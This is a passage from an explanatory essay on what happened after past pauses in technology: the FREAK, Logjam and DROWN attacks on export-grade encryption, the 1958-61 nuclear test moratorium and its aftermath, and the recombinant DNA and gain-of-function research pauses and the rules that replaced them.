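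Public keys weakened for the same reason, and because mathematicians found better attacks. By 2015, breaking a 512-bit RSA key took about a third of a core-year (the work one processor core does in a year). Anyone could rent hundreds of cores online and finish within hours for about $100. Adrian and colleagues estimate that a 768-bit key would take about 900 core-years and a 1,024-bit key more than a million.

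Faster computers endangered anyone whose software could still use a key length chosen in the 1990s. People who had moved to longer keys didn't face this danger, since adding bits makes little extra work for the user and a great deal for the attacker.

### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

When a browser connects to an HTTPS site, it sends a list of the ciphers it can use and the server picks one. In the 1990s, a server had to accept export ciphers to serve customers with export browsers, so the designers of SSL and its successor, TLS, included them as an option. They dropped the option from the next version, TLS 1.1, after the government relaxed the limits. However, *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) found that software libraries still contained the code for export ciphers and some servers still accepted them.

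In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks showing that leaving the old ciphers in place was unsafe. Server operators had thought it harmless because modern browsers never requested those ciphers, and removing them might have cut off customers with old machines. Mail servers were even more permissive, because their operators assumed that bad encryption was better than none.

The FREAK attack, announced in March 2015, required an attacker who could intercept and alter traffic between a browser and a server. The attacker changed the browser's request into a request for export encryption, and the server replied with a 512-bit RSA key. Many browsers, including Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome, had a bug that made them accept this short key even though they had not asked for one. Servers often kept the same short key for days, which gave the attacker plenty of time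 to break it, impersonate the site and read whatever the user sent.

Logjam followed two months later and used a similar trick against key exchange, the method that Alice and Bob used with the numbers 3 and 17. In real exchanges the 17 is a very large prime, but the export version limited it to 512 bits, or about 155 digits. Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a browser bug. The server's signature did not cover its choice of cipher, so an attacker could disguise an export exchange as a normal one.

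Many servers also used the same primes. Among the million most popular sites, 92% of the vulnerable ones used one of two primes, mainly because one of these came built into many versions of Apache, a widely used web server. After a week of calculations for each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual exchange in about 70 seconds.

DROWN, an attack published in March 2016, could decrypt connections even when the browser and server had used modern encryption. An attacker recorded about 1,000 connections, then sent altered copies of their encrypted keys to a server that still accepted SSL 2.0. By breaking 40-bit keys in the replies, the attacker could eventually decrypt one of the recorded connections. The attack took less than eight hours and cost $440 in rented computing. The old server could be a different machine, such as a forgotten mail server, if it used the same RSA key.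 As a result, 33% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable, although only 17% accepted SSL 2.0 themselves.

| Attack | Weak element | All HTTPS servers | Servers with browser-trusted certificates | HTTPS sites among the top million domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA keys | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | 512-bit key exchange | not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | SSL 2.0 with 40-bit keys | 33% | 22% | 25% |

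The FREAK figures are the share of servers that accepted export RSA keys in scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). A user was at risk only if the browser was also vulnerable.

### The clean-up

Within about a week of the FREAK announcement, the share of trusted servers accepting export RSA fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) reports that most of those servers belonged to content distribution networks, companies such as Akamai that deliver pages for many websites. A few companies could therefore fix millions of servers. Among the most popular domains, where many owners had to act separately, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5% in the same week.

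DROWN was harder to fix because an organisation had to find every old machine that shared a key with its website. Threatpost (2016) reported that 16% of servers were still vulnerable five months after the announcement, while support for export key exchange had dropped to about 1%.

David Adrian, who worked on all three attacks, told Threatpost that probably nobody had used any of them against real targets, except perhaps governments using FREAK. Secret use is hard to rule out, but no known wave of thefts followed. The harm was mostly the risk people faced for years without knowing it, plus the work of removing it.

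### How much the export limits were to blame

FREAK and Logjam depended directly on export keys, and without the export limits the designers of SSL and TLS would have had no reason to include such short ones. DROWN resulted only partly from the limits, because it also exploited design flaws in SSL 2.0, which a better version had replaced in 1996 but which nobody formally retired until 2011. The short keys did make the attack cheap. If the shortest key had been 56 bits, each search would have taken 65,536 times as long, and the cost would have risen from $440 to roughly $29 million.

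A faster form of DROWN exploited a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and needed no large search. 26% of HTTPS servers were vulnerable to it. The bug was also partly a result of the export limits, because it involved the step in which a browser sends some of its key unencrypted, and only export ciphers needed that step.

Old designs also survive without export laws. Adrian and colleagues estimated that special hardware costing about $13 million could do the preparatory work to break one widely shared 1,024-bit prime in a year. An eavesdropper who did this could have read connections to 18% of the most popular HTTPS sites. Breaking a second prime would have exposed traffic to about two-thirds of the servers for one common type of private business network. No export rule had required that length; people chose it when it was strong enough, then failed to replace it. Some weak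 encryption would therefore have lingered after 2000 anyway, but the export limits made it much weaker from the start and put it into common standards.

This danger differs from the one in the overhang argument. The attacks came fifteen years after the release, and not because strong encryption had arrived too fast for people to learn how to use it safely. Computing power did keep growing, as in the overhang argument, but it caused harm by making old products easier to break. A slower release would not have helped, because more years of export versions would have put more short keys into use. Setting a deadline for removing the export ciphers once the law no longer required them would have helped.

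A complete ban on exports might have avoided this problem, because there would have been no weakened version to support. It would also have left foreign customers with no American encryption and given companies like Brokat a larger market. The compromise let trade continue, but the security problems it caused outlasted the law. In 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities in TETRA, a radio standard used by public safety organisations in many countries, and Vermeer traces some of them to the same practice of building in export-grade encryption.

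## Nuclear testing after the moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From early November 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons, but their laboratories kept designing them. The Soviet Union resumed testing a day after announcing that it would, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. This surge looks more like the jump described in the overhang argument than anything that happened in genetics or cryptography. The halt covered almost everyone in the field, and it ended suddenly and completely.

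### An informal halt

Time wrote in September 1961 that the testing halt had begun as a concession by both sides to worldwide alarm about radioactive contamination of the air. *Statement by the Prime Minister*, by Australia's Robert Menzies (1961), recalls that the Western powers proposed in July 1957 that experts design an inspection system, but the Soviet Union did not respond. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), President Eisenhower's moratorium took effect the same day, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain from testing. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, and then stopped.

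The moratorium was not backed by a treaty or inspections. France, which was not part of it, exploded its first three bombs in 1960. Negotiators in Geneva could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) explains that the Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections partly because spies might discover that it had exaggerated its arsenal. Wider disarmament talks broke up in June 1960 when the Soviet delegation walked out, according to diplomats' recollections in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016).

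On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again. President Kennedy, who had been considering the same step, appealed to Khrushchev without success and ordered underground tests on 5 September. The first took place ten days later.

### Work without explosions

The moratorium banned only nuclear explosions, so other work could continue. For example, American scientists planned a programme of peaceful nuclear explosions and rehearsed parts of it with ordinary explosives. They carried out its first nuclear explosion in December 1961, three months after the United States resumed testing.

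Some of the work concerned safety. Before the halt, the United States had used full tests to check that a weapon would not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off by accident. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory studied the same danger with a few dozen experiments that released too little nuclear energy for the government to count them as tests. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, reports that the Soviet Union ran about 100 very small experiments of this general type over the life of its programme.

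Laboratories could therefore improve their designs during the halt, but they couldn't confirm with a full explosion that the new ones worked. This should have produced a growing backlog of untested designs. Pressure to resume testing suggests that it did, though it doesn't show how large the backlog was. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) calls the moratorium fragile from the start because weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume.

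### Tests and yields, 1955 to 1964

The table gives the number of tests and their total yield, meaning the energy they released. One megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT, or by about 67 Hiroshima bombs.

| Year | US tests | US megatons | Soviet tests | Soviet megatons | British tests | British megatons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 20.8 | 9 | 2.0 | 6 | 0.1 |
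| 1957 | 32 | 0.3 | 16 | 6.2 | 7 | 3.1 |
| 1958 | 77 | 35.6 | 34 | 16.2 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 0.1 | 59 | 86.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 36.6 | 79 | 133.8 | 2 | – |
| 1963 | 43 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | – |
| 1964 | 45 | 1.1 | 9 | 0.1 | 2 | – |

The American counts come from the U.S. Department of Energy and the Soviet ones from an official 1996 Russian list, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces. The British counts up to 1958 come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. From 1962 Britain tested jointly with the United States, and the table gives no separate yield for those tests.

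Yields are less certain than counts. The Soviet figures come from *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* by Norris and Cochran, who worked for an American environmental group and used the Russian list. Most of the American figures come from their earlier *United States Nuclear Tests* (1994). That paper put American yield in 1962 at only 24 megatons, because the government had published many yields as broad ranges and Norris and Cochran had to assume an average for each. The figure of 36.6 megatons is the sum of the yields of individual tests listed by the United Nations radiation committee, UNSCEAR (2000), in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. It leaves out underground tests, which added little. The British yields are UNSCEAR's world totals minus the American and Soviet yields.

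The year 1958 is a poor guide to the normal pace of testing, because all sides hurried to test before the halt. The Soviet Union carried out 21 of its 34 tests that year in the five weeks from 30 September to 3 November, and those 21 accounted for about four-fifths of its yield for the year. The United States set off 15 explosions above ground in Nevada between 19 September and 30 October, besides underground and safety tests. Some of these tests would probably have taken place in 1959 if there had been no halt.

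### Did the burst make up for the missed tests?

To see whether the countries made up for lost time, we can compare how much each tested in the four years from 1959 to 1962 with how much it would have tested at its earlier pace. The next table calculates that pace in three ways. The 1955–57 average leaves out the rush of 1958, the 1955–58 average spreads it over four years, and the 1958 rate treats it as normal.

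| | Actual, 1959–62 | At the 1955–57 average | At the 1955–58 average | At the 1958 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests | 138 | 41 | 65 | 136 |
| US tests | 106 | 91 | 145 | 308 |
| British tests | 2 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| Soviet megatons | 220 | 13 | 26 | 65 |
| US megatons | 37 | 28 | 57 | 142 |

By the end of 1962, the Soviet Union had made up for its missed tests on all three measures. It carried out 138 tests in sixteen months, slightly more than it would have carried out in four full years at the 1958 rate, and at least twice as many as either average implies. The total yield, 220 megatons, exceeded the estimates by even more. Five huge explosions released 127 megatons, but the remaining 93 also exceed the highest estimate in the table.

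The American record is more mixed. The United States conducted 96 tests in 1962, compared with 77 in 1958, and released about the same energy in both years. But its four-year total exceeds only the lowest estimate, so it had probably not made up the whole gap. It then conducted about 44 tests a year in 1963 and 1964, nearly twice the average for 1955–57. Britain made up almost none of its own gap.

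These estimates all assume a steady pace, but testing had been growing quickly. Soviet tests roughly doubled each year from 1956 to 1958. If they had kept doubling, the Soviet Union would have carried out 544 tests in 1962 alone and about 1,000 over the four years. Such growth is hard to believe, but if the trend is the right baseline, even the Soviet Union fell far short of fully catching up.

Test counts also measure how much a country experimented rather than how much it learned. Total yield is an even worse measure of progress. The largest Soviet explosion before the halt released 2.9 megatons, and in October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. But it never deployed that bomb, whose main value was probably as a demonstration. The United States had reached 15 megatons in 1954 and never tested anything larger.

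### A backlog of designs or a political decision?

A backlog partly explains the burst of testing. The Soviet Union could hardly have carried out 59 tests between 1 September and 4 November 1961, almost one a day, without a large stock of untested devices and plans. Missile technology had also advanced during the halt, which raised new questions for the testers. According to Norris and Cochran, five Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962, four of them in space, probably helped to develop defences against ballistic missiles.

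But the backlog can't easily explain the differences between the three countries. All three stopped testing at about the same time and became free to resume at about the same time. The United States had tested the most before the halt and had at least as much reason as the Soviet Union to have a large backlog. Yet it carried out only ten tests in the rest of 1961, all underground, and didn't test in the air again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

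Britain is the clearest exception, with no burst of tests after a halt of almost three years. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, used government archives and found great reluctance in Britain to resume testing and, contrary to the stereotype, no strong lobbying for tests from the military or atomic scientists. Britain had begun to share weapons information with the United States in 1958, so it may have needed fewer tests of its own.

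Preparation better explains the difference between the Soviet Union and the United States. Nobody can organise 59 tests at several sites in a day, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. Kennedy was still deciding whether to resume testing when the Soviet tests began. On 2 September, American officials were discussing a joint statement with Britain urging the Soviet Union to stop testing in the atmosphere, according to the document list in the U.S. Department of State's *September 1961*.

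The order of events was also the reverse of that in the overhang argument. In 1961 the Soviet Union prepared a jump in testing, then ended the moratorium to carry it out. The moratorium may have made the test series larger, but the wish to test also helped end the moratorium. If any participant can leave a pause at a day's notice, the pause is likely to end when one of them is ready to move fast, and the others will start from behind.

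The timing suggests political motives as well. East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall on 13 August 1961, eighteen days before the Soviet announcement, at a tense point in the dispute over the city. Time magazine judged that Khrushchev had expected the criticism and decided that "fear was better than love" for his purposes. Bowdoin College attributes the decision to the deadlock over inspection in Geneva. These explanations are compatible and none requires a backlog, although a backlog would have been useful to a government that wanted to frighten its rivals.

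Rivalry then kept the pace of testing high. After the Soviet series of autumn 1961, the United States ran a long series of tests in the Pacific from April 1962. The Soviet Union began its next atmospheric series on 1 August and set off 78 explosions by 25 December. This pattern looks more like two countries responding to each other than scientists only working through a backlog, in which case the Soviet programme should have slowed after the first rush. Each side had agreed to hold back only while its rivals did, as with the interwar limits on warships.

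The 1962 tests were also partly a rush to beat the next restriction. Norris and Cochran attribute the American peak that year to the expectation of a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space. The Soviet Union ended the year with eleven explosions in eight days at its Arctic test site, then carried out none in 1963. The nuclear powers had rushed in the same way in autumn 1958, before the moratorium began. Some of the tests that look like a backlog from 1959 and 1960 may therefore have been brought forward from 1963 and 1964.

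The backlog probably made the Soviet burst of testing larger and allowed it to start quickly. Government decisions better explain why a burst happened immediately in the Soviet Union, after a delay in the United States, and hardly at all in Britain.

### Fallout from the two series

The burst of testing caused measurable harm. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission) and, in the largest bombs, by joining light ones (fusion). Fission produces most of the radioactive debris that falls to earth as fallout, so a test's fission yield is a better guide to fallout than its total yield. The 50-megaton bomb, for example, got only 3% of its energy from fission, so it produced little fallout for its size.

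Tests in 1961 and 1962 produced more than half of the world's long-range fallout from weapons testing. UNSCEAR estimates that atmospheric tests from 1945 to 1980 spread debris from about 160 megatons of fission around the globe. The 1961 and 1962 tests account for 90 megatons of that, compared with about 21 from 1958.

These figures rest on reported yields and on assumptions about how much of each came from fission, but fallout measurements support the total. Scientists tracked how much strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission, reached the ground each year, and the worldwide amount matches about 155 megatons of fission. Debris from large explosions can stay in the upper atmosphere for months or years, so people's exposure peaked in 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in the air.

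IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, cites an earlier UNSCEAR estimate that all atmospheric tests will eventually give the world's population a total dose of about 30 million person-sieverts (the radiation dose added up over everyone exposed). About 93% of it comes from radioactive material that people eat or breathe in. If the dose is roughly proportional to the debris, the tests in 1961 and 1962 account for about 17 million of these person-sieverts. Much of this comes from long-lived carbon-14 and will reach people in tiny amounts over thousands of years. By about 2000, fallout made up only 0.2% of the average background dose in Britain.

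From 1959 to 1962, tests spread debris from about 90 megatons of fission. Four more years at the 1958 rate would have spread about 82 megatons' worth, and four years at the 1955–58 average about 33. The total was therefore probably higher than steady testing would have produced. This does not show that the moratorium increased fallout overall, because the Soviet Union might have held its large test series even without the moratorium. The burst of testing after the moratorium concentrated the exposure in a short period.

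The tests created another danger in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union fired nuclear-armed missiles to high altitude on 22 and 28 October and 1 November. The United States launched nuclear-armed rockets from Johnston Island in the Pacific on 20 and 26 October and 1 November. Either side could have mistaken the other's test launch for an attack.

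### Safer methods and the 1963 treaty

American nuclear tests in Nevada were better contained after the moratorium. Before it, they normally released radioactivity that instruments detected outside the site. After September 1961 such releases were the exception, because most tests there took place underground. Underground testing predated the moratorium, as the United States had carried out its first fully contained underground test in September 1957. Of the 96 American tests in 1962, 40 still took place in the air, on the surface or under water, most of them in the Pacific.

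The United States and Britain also continued to study weapon accidents. In May and June 1963 they carried out four joint tests in which ordinary explosives scattered nuclear material, to learn how far it would spread if a weapon blew up in storage or transport. These tests, like the small experiments during the halt, show that safety work did not depend entirely on full nuclear explosions.

Public reaction to the fallout led to the larger change. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, concern about the new tests finally created enough pressure for an agreement. Disarmament talks had reopened in Geneva in March 1962 with eighteen countries, eight of them outside both Cold War blocs. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and it took effect on 10 October. Governments had spent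 years trying to ban all tests (National Security Archive, 2003). The negotiators left out underground tests to avoid the dispute over inspection that had blocked the earlier talks.

The burst of testing therefore contributed to a lasting safety rule, a test ban. The moratorium probably deserves little credit for the ban, because the three governments had begun discussing one before the moratorium started, and the world received a great deal of fallout before they agreed on it. France and China did not sign, and atmospheric tests continued until 1980.

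The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end weapons development. The United States had already moved all its tests underground in November 1962. The Soviet Union spent more than a year without testing, partly to prepare for large-scale underground work, and resumed in March 1964. American tests averaged 43 a year in the 1960s, up from 19 in the 1950s. The explosions were much smaller than before. Soviet tests from 1964 to the last one in 1990 totaled 38 megatons, about a sixth of the total for the sixteen months from September 1961.

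## Two pauses in biology that ended in new safety rules

Biologists have twice paused research and resumed it under new safety rules, whereas the nuclear powers resumed testing before they agreed on a lasting rule. In 1974, biologists put off some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses. Neither pause is known to have led to a dangerous surge. The new rules may explain that, or the pauses may have been too short and too narrow to create a backlog.

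### What recombinant DNA made possible

Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms at particular points and join the pieces. When they put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein that the added gene codes for. For example, a bacterium with the human insulin gene can produce insulin for people with diabetes.

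Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the controversy, credits the first man-made DNA hybrid to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his colleagues in 1972. Their method was slow and difficult. A year later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler one, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

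Biologists had started to worry before then. Berg's laboratory had planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the cancer researcher Robert Pollack warned that such bacteria might spread cancer genes to people. Berg was indignant but dropped the *E. coli* experiment. In January 1973 nearly 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss laboratory hazards, including sucking liquids into glass tubes by mouth. Research continued after the meeting. Scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials, and some described alarming experiments whose dangers they had not considered.

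### The halt of 1974 and the second Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in three leading journals. They asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins or cancer-causing genes. The request had no legal force, but Distillations reports that research stopped, officially or unofficially, around the world. (Soviet weapons laboratories, which worked in secret, were expanding at the time.)

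More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines. He complained that nobody could measure the risks. After days of deadlock, a group of lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers then worked late into the night on a proposal, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning.

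The proposal sorted experiments into four levels of risk and required stricter containment, meaning the equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside a laboratory, at each higher level. It also called for continuous review so the rules could be loosened or tightened as scientists learned more. Distillations describes this as the end of the moratorium, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* says the meeting recommended extending it. Each account is partly right, because the scientists agreed that most experiments could go ahead under containment but advised against the most dangerous ones until better facilities existed.

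A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted interim rules by the next day. The halt therefore lasted about seven months for most experiments. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, but they bound only the researchers it funded.

That evening the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard University's plan for a containment laboratory. Two weeks later the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal rules by requiring a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to impose legal controls, but none became law.

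### How NIH relaxed the guidelines

NIH began loosening the rules with a major revision in December 1978. After further revisions over the next few years, most experiments required only ordinary laboratory precautions.

New evidence had made the original fears look exaggerated. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding foreign DNA alone could not turn the strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also ran tests in mice and found little sign that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus could pass on an infection.

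Scientists did this work after the halt, and the mouse tests required the technique that Berg's letter had asked them to use with care. This supports one step of the overhang argument, that people learn about a technology's dangers partly by working with it. But the tests needed only a few researchers in a high-containment laboratory. Everyone else could have kept to the stricter rules, or even remained paused, during the tests.

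The guidelines also created lasting oversight. Institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee and report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures. Nearly 50 years after the first version, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, including unmodified disease organisms, while removing unnecessary bureaucracy for low-risk work. The public could comment until 19 October 2026. The draft would require institutions to report every incident in their two highest-containment types of laboratory (NIH, 2026).

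### Did genetic engineering surge?

Genetic engineering grew very quickly after 1975, but probably not because of a backlog from the halt. In April 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, one of the first companies based on recombinant DNA. Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978. American regulators approved it in 1982, seven years after the second Asilomar meeting, and it became the first recombinant DNA medicine to reach the market.

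It is hard to say whether any of this was catch-up growth. Berg's hybrid was less than two years old when the halt began, and the simpler method was only about a year old. Counts of funded projects or papers would start near zero, so they would show enormous percentage growth after 1975 with or without a halt. A young field with a new, simpler method and obvious medical uses should grow fast anyway.

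The halt was also too short to explain much of the growth. In seven months, a field that doubled every year would fall behind its trend by a factor of only about 1.5. Even if the field had caught up fully, that would have added one modest burst to growth that continued for many years.

The rules held back some of the work after the halt ended. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which was racing Genentech to make human insulin, wanted to use natural human DNA. The guidelines required such strict containment for this that in 1978 the group had to do its experiment at a military laboratory at Porton Down in England. Genentech's partners made it first by building the insulin gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines restricted much less. The restrictions therefore led researchers to a different method but did not stop them from making human insulin.

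Issues in Science and Technology reports that Cambridge quickly became a centre of biotechnology after it passed its ordinance, and argues that public involvement built the trust this growth required. The city's success shows that an industry can grow quickly under unusually strict local rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules helped, because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway.

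### Were the original fears sound?

No known outbreak or epidemic has come from the kinds of experiment that worried scientists in 1974. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless recombinant DNA experiments done by then had been a hazard to public health. This could mean that the rules worked or that the danger was never serious.

If strict containment had been preventing disasters, accidents should have become more common once the rules were relaxed and thousands of researchers could do the same experiments in ordinary laboratories. No such increase appeared, so the original fears were probably exaggerated for most experiments. The most dangerous experiments stayed under special controls, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

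Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". He was right that most of the experiments were safe, but nobody knew this in 1974, and finding out how to proceed was worth a delay of only seven months. The political consequences were more serious than the delay. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would alarm the public and lead to harmful restrictions on all research. The national restrictions he feared never came, but by 1977 Berg was spending so much time on hearings and letters that he had little left for his own work. When a television interviewer asked him that year whether he regretted speaking out, he declined to answer.

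Other critics worried less about accidents than about how the technique would be used and who should decide. Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it would lead to the genetic engineering of people, and asked whether scientists should use it at all. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, argued that scientists were not competent to weigh the risks and benefits on society's behalf. The organisers had limited the agenda to biological hazards, which made agreement easier but left these objections to politicians and the public, and a good safety record does not answer them.

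### The funding pause of 2014

The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a disease organism in ways that may make it more harmful or more contagious. Researchers hope this work will help them predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that an accident or deliberate misuse of the results could start a pandemic.

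The dispute became prominent when two research teams wrote papers on altered bird flu viruses. A US advisory board first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how that compromise failed and the board met again in 2012 to choose between full publication and none. The board supported full publication. Flu researchers had meanwhile begun a voluntary pause, which lasted about a year.

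In 2014 federal laboratories had several safety lapses with dangerous organisms. The government responded in October by halting funding for new studies meant to give influenza, SARS and MERS viruses new functions, as The Scientist reported. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.

The pause affected 21 projects that NIH supported, but NIH soon let 10 of them continue. The government was supposed to use the pause to assess the risks and benefits and write a policy, which took a little over three years. In December 2017 NIH lifted the funding ban and began requiring another layer of expert review before funding work likely to make a virus more dangerous, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

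### What resumed after 2017

Work in the restricted category did not surge. By early 2019 the new review had cleared two of the paused bird flu projects to resume, and it covered only about three projects in its first few years. Scientists had dropped or changed some of the other paused work. With so few projects, even a full recovery would not have looked like a surge.

These numbers may miss some relevant research, because they depend on what officials chose to send for review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the Covid-19 pandemic, and concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, China, led the government to require special review for more studies. If the earlier definition was too narrow, risky work could have grown without being counted. The period after 2019 is also hard to interpret, because the pandemic greatly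 increased coronavirus research for reasons unrelated to the pause.

The safety record is even less informative. A 1 in 1,000 chance per project per year would be alarmingly high for an accident that might start a pandemic. Yet three projects running for five years at that risk would have a 98.5% chance of causing no such accident, so the absence of a known disaster is weak evidence that the review made the research safe. The recombinant DNA record is much stronger evidence because thousands of laboratories did the experiments over decades.

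### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

The government announced broader rules in May 2024, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. That July, Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science and needs to be flexible. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in some countries and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

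NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would accept no new applications for such work. A second *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in June, ordered an end to projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and a temporary halt to others. NIH then suspended more than 40 awards. According to the Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation for people with HIV and tuberculosis, at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, and NIH flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter.

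The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, but this one was much broader. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research faulted the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests.

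The new policy missed its 2025 deadline. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared on 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. It covers two broad categories, international research of concern and dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the international rules, agencies cannot fund research in countries of concern, and they must assess the risks before they fund potentially threatening work in countries with inadequate oversight. Within the gain-of-function category, the policy sets different rules for two kinds of research:

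- **Dangerous gain-of-function research** can no longer receive federal money. The policy defines it by its likely results, such as making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, together with the possibility of serious consequences for society.
- **Potentially dangerous research** can receive money only after a new independent body has reviewed it. Researchers must plan changes to the experiment that keep it out of the prohibited group.

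The review body should normally decide within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. Each year it may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders said the work posed no such danger. Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

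The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and a ban would require further legal action. But institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report such work each year, and officials are considering broader controls.

Reactions to the policy were mixed. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Much depends on how officials interpret phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences".

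The July policy did not immediately end the 2025 suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects can go forward for review only once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described these projects as paused. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the review body, 17 November for guidance to research institutions, and mid-January 2027 for some other steps.

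### Too little backlog, or better rules?

The two completed pauses differed in almost everything except that review or containment replaced the halt.

| | Recombinant DNA | Virus experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 1974 to February 1975 | October 2014 to December 2017 |
| Length | About 7 months | About 38 months |
| Who stopped the work | Scientists, by voluntary agreement | The US government, mainly by withholding money |
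| Scope | Some experiments in a new field, worldwide | 21 NIH projects, 10 of them soon exempted |
| What replaced the halt | Four levels of containment | Review of individual projects before funding |
| Later changes | Rules relaxed from 1978 | Wider rules announced in 2024 and replaced in 2026 |

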